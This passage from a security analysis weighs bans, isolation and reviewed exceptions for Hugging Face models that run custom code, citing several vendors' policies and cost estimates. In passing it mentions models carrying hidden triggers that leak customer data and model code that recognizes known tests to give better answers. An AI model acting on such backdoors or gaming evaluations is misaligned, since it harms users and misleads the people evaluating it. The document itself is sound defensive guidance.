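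Cloud platforms can do part of this work. SageMaker containers can reach the internet by default, but AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) describes a setting, EnableNetworkIsolation, that blocks all outbound calls, even to Amazon's storage service, and gives the container no AWS credentials. SageMaker still fetches the model and stores the results, but it does so outside the container with its own access rights. Customers can instead restrict a private network by hand, but AWS warns that this takes more configuration and that they may get it wrong.

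Isolation saves the most work when a team tries many models and keeps few. For example, the setup might take 16 hours once, each test one more hour, and a review by two readers 18 hours. For a team that tries five models and adopts one, reviewing all five would take 90 hours, while testing all five in isolation and reviewing only the adopted model would take 39. The organization also needs a spare GPU machine, and people will lose time whenever a package is missing, since nobody can download it from inside the isolated environment.

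A test without incident is weak evidence that the code is safe. Ali and Case's ModelShield system records what a model does to the operating system while the model loads and runs. It caught only 47 of 84 malicious files in a standard test set. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, often just printing a message, and others needed Windows or a missing package. Code that waits for a particular input or a timer can also do nothing harmful during the test. Of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, 19 acted only when the model ran, so a test that only loads the model is even weaker evidence.

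Code can also escape a container. One variant of the fake Qwen2 models could escape into the host server, so the evaluation machine should hold nothing else of value. Isolation doesn't make the test results trustworthy either, because the model author's code computes the answers and could recognize a well-known test and give better answers to it.

Much of the protection is lost in production, where the model receives confidential data and sends answers to users. A hidden trigger could then pass one customer's text to another without any network access of its own. Organizations should therefore require a review before production and automatically delete evaluation machines after, say, two weeks, so that none gradually becomes a permanent service.

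Isolation is useful for supported models too. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* recommends treating every model load as possible code execution, regardless of the safety flags.

### What named organizations do

Several companies have published rules that combine a default ban with exceptions. *Hugging Face Models on Foundry Managed Compute* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a catalog of thousands of models that Hugging Face runs with Microsoft. The companies inspect each candidate for custom code, and any model that needs outside Python at load time is "either remediated or excluded". The article says models in the catalog have no remote-code paths "unless rigorously reviewed". Microsoft stores the weights in its own cloud, so customers can run the models without connecting to Hugging Face.

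Exoscale, a European cloud provider, makes its exceptions by publisher. *Trusted Model Providers* lists 19 Hugging Face accounts whose models may run remote code, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Microsoft. Customers can request another publisher through a support ticket that gives the model's address, its intended use and any extra packages it needs. Approving publishers takes far less work than reviewing each model. But the approval covers an account rather than a specific version of the code, so code from an attacker who took over one of the 19 accounts would pass the check.

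NVIDIA builds a similar list into Megatron Bridge, its software for moving models between Hugging Face and NVIDIA's training tools. According to NVIDIA's *bridge.models.hf_pretrained.utils*, explicitly setting `trust_remote_code` to True or False always overrides the list. If the user leaves it unset, the software allows remote code from listed publishers, such as DeepSeek and Google, and blocks it from everyone else. An organization that bans only `trust_remote_code=True` could therefore run remote code without breaking its own rule, which is another reason to require an explicit False.

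Ant Group's mirror gives some idea of the hardware that large-scale scanning requires. Its models and datasets took up 179 terabytes, and the scanner ran on a server with two 64-core processors and two high-end GPUs. Few organizations need to copy a whole hub, and a mirror of 20 approved models would need much less storage and computing power.

None of these organizations has published how many models it rejected, how long its reviews took or how many attacks it stopped. Nobody appears to have measured how many incidents bans, reviews or isolation prevented, or how much time teams lost to these rules. Organizations can improve on the guesses in the example by recording their own review hours, exception requests and waiting times.

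### Four cases

A researcher who wants to test a model for a day should use an isolated machine, because thirty hours of preparation or a wait of several weeks would be too much for a one-day test. If the researcher has only a laptop with personal logins, a rented machine without credentials is safer. If the test needs confidential data, the researcher should instead use a supported model or ask for a review.

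A company that serves customers should usually vendor a valuable model's code, unless the company's serving engine already supports the architecture. Suppose the model is worth an extra €5,000 a week and malicious code could cause €5 million in damage. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even delay is about six days. If a supported model is nearly as good and the new one is worth only an extra €200 a week, the break-even delay is 55 weeks, and the company should wait. In both cases, it can evaluate the model in isolation first.

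A regulated or classified site should ban remote code and normally wait for library support, because the possible damage is large and hard to express in money. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies recommends a registry of model versions that the organization has verified, tested and approved, with new tests for each version, but it sets no rule for custom modeling code. A site that waits still has to put the newer library through its own approval process. If no supported model can do an important job, the site could rewrite the forward pass from the published description, or copy the code into its own repository after two people have reviewed it.

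Disconnecting such a site from the internet makes theft harder, but malicious code could still destroy files or falsify results. The site may also receive security fixes late, because someone has to carry each update in.

A small team with no reviewer should ban remote code and use supported models. The team could also rent a model from a service that checks custom code, preferably one that reviews the code itself and not just the publisher. An AI reviewer can give limited help. In a scan of 120,000 repositories, *MalTotal* flagged 1,553 as potentially malicious, and human checks found that 502 of those were false alarms. The team can reject every model the tool flags, losing some harmless ones, but it should not treat a clean result as approval.

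Hiring an outside reviewer would change the choice if the model is valuable enough. At €200 an hour for both the initial work and the upkeep, the break-even delay in the main example rises from 4.2 to 7.6 weeks. The team would also need someone to maintain the copy after the reviewer leaves.

### A flat ban or reviewed exceptions

A flat ban has a great advantage over review because a program can check compliance with it. No program can check whether a reviewer was paying attention, and in the experiment with hidden triggers, nearly everyone missed them even after a warning. A ban also protects reviewers from pressure, since it is hard to reject a model once colleagues have built a product around it.

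However, the program checks only the flag, and the library flaws of 2026 allowed code to run with the flag off. In the main example, a ten-week wait under the ban also costs €5,120 more than vendoring. An exception for vendored models doesn't have to weaken the check, because they load from an installed package with the flag off. Reviewers can still make mistakes, but production servers can reject the flag in every case.

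The argument for exceptions is that people get useful models earlier and have less reason to break the rules in secret. The workarounds Siddiq and colleagues found, such as patching the library to bypass the flag, are worse than an open exception because nobody reviews them or knows they exist.

A supporter of the ban can fairly reply that the study does not show whether exceptions reduce such workarounds, and that a two-month procedure would probably encourage them as much as a ban. Isolation also lets people test models early without an exception for production.

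For an organization with competent reviewers, the best arrangement is probably to keep the flag off on every production server, allow unreviewed code only on isolated test machines, and admit new architectures to production as vendored packages. An organization that rarely needs a new architecture, or has nobody who can review one, is better off with a flat ban. If an organization wants one model a year with a ten-week wait, the exception procedure is cheaper than a flat ban as long as it costs less than €5,120 a year.
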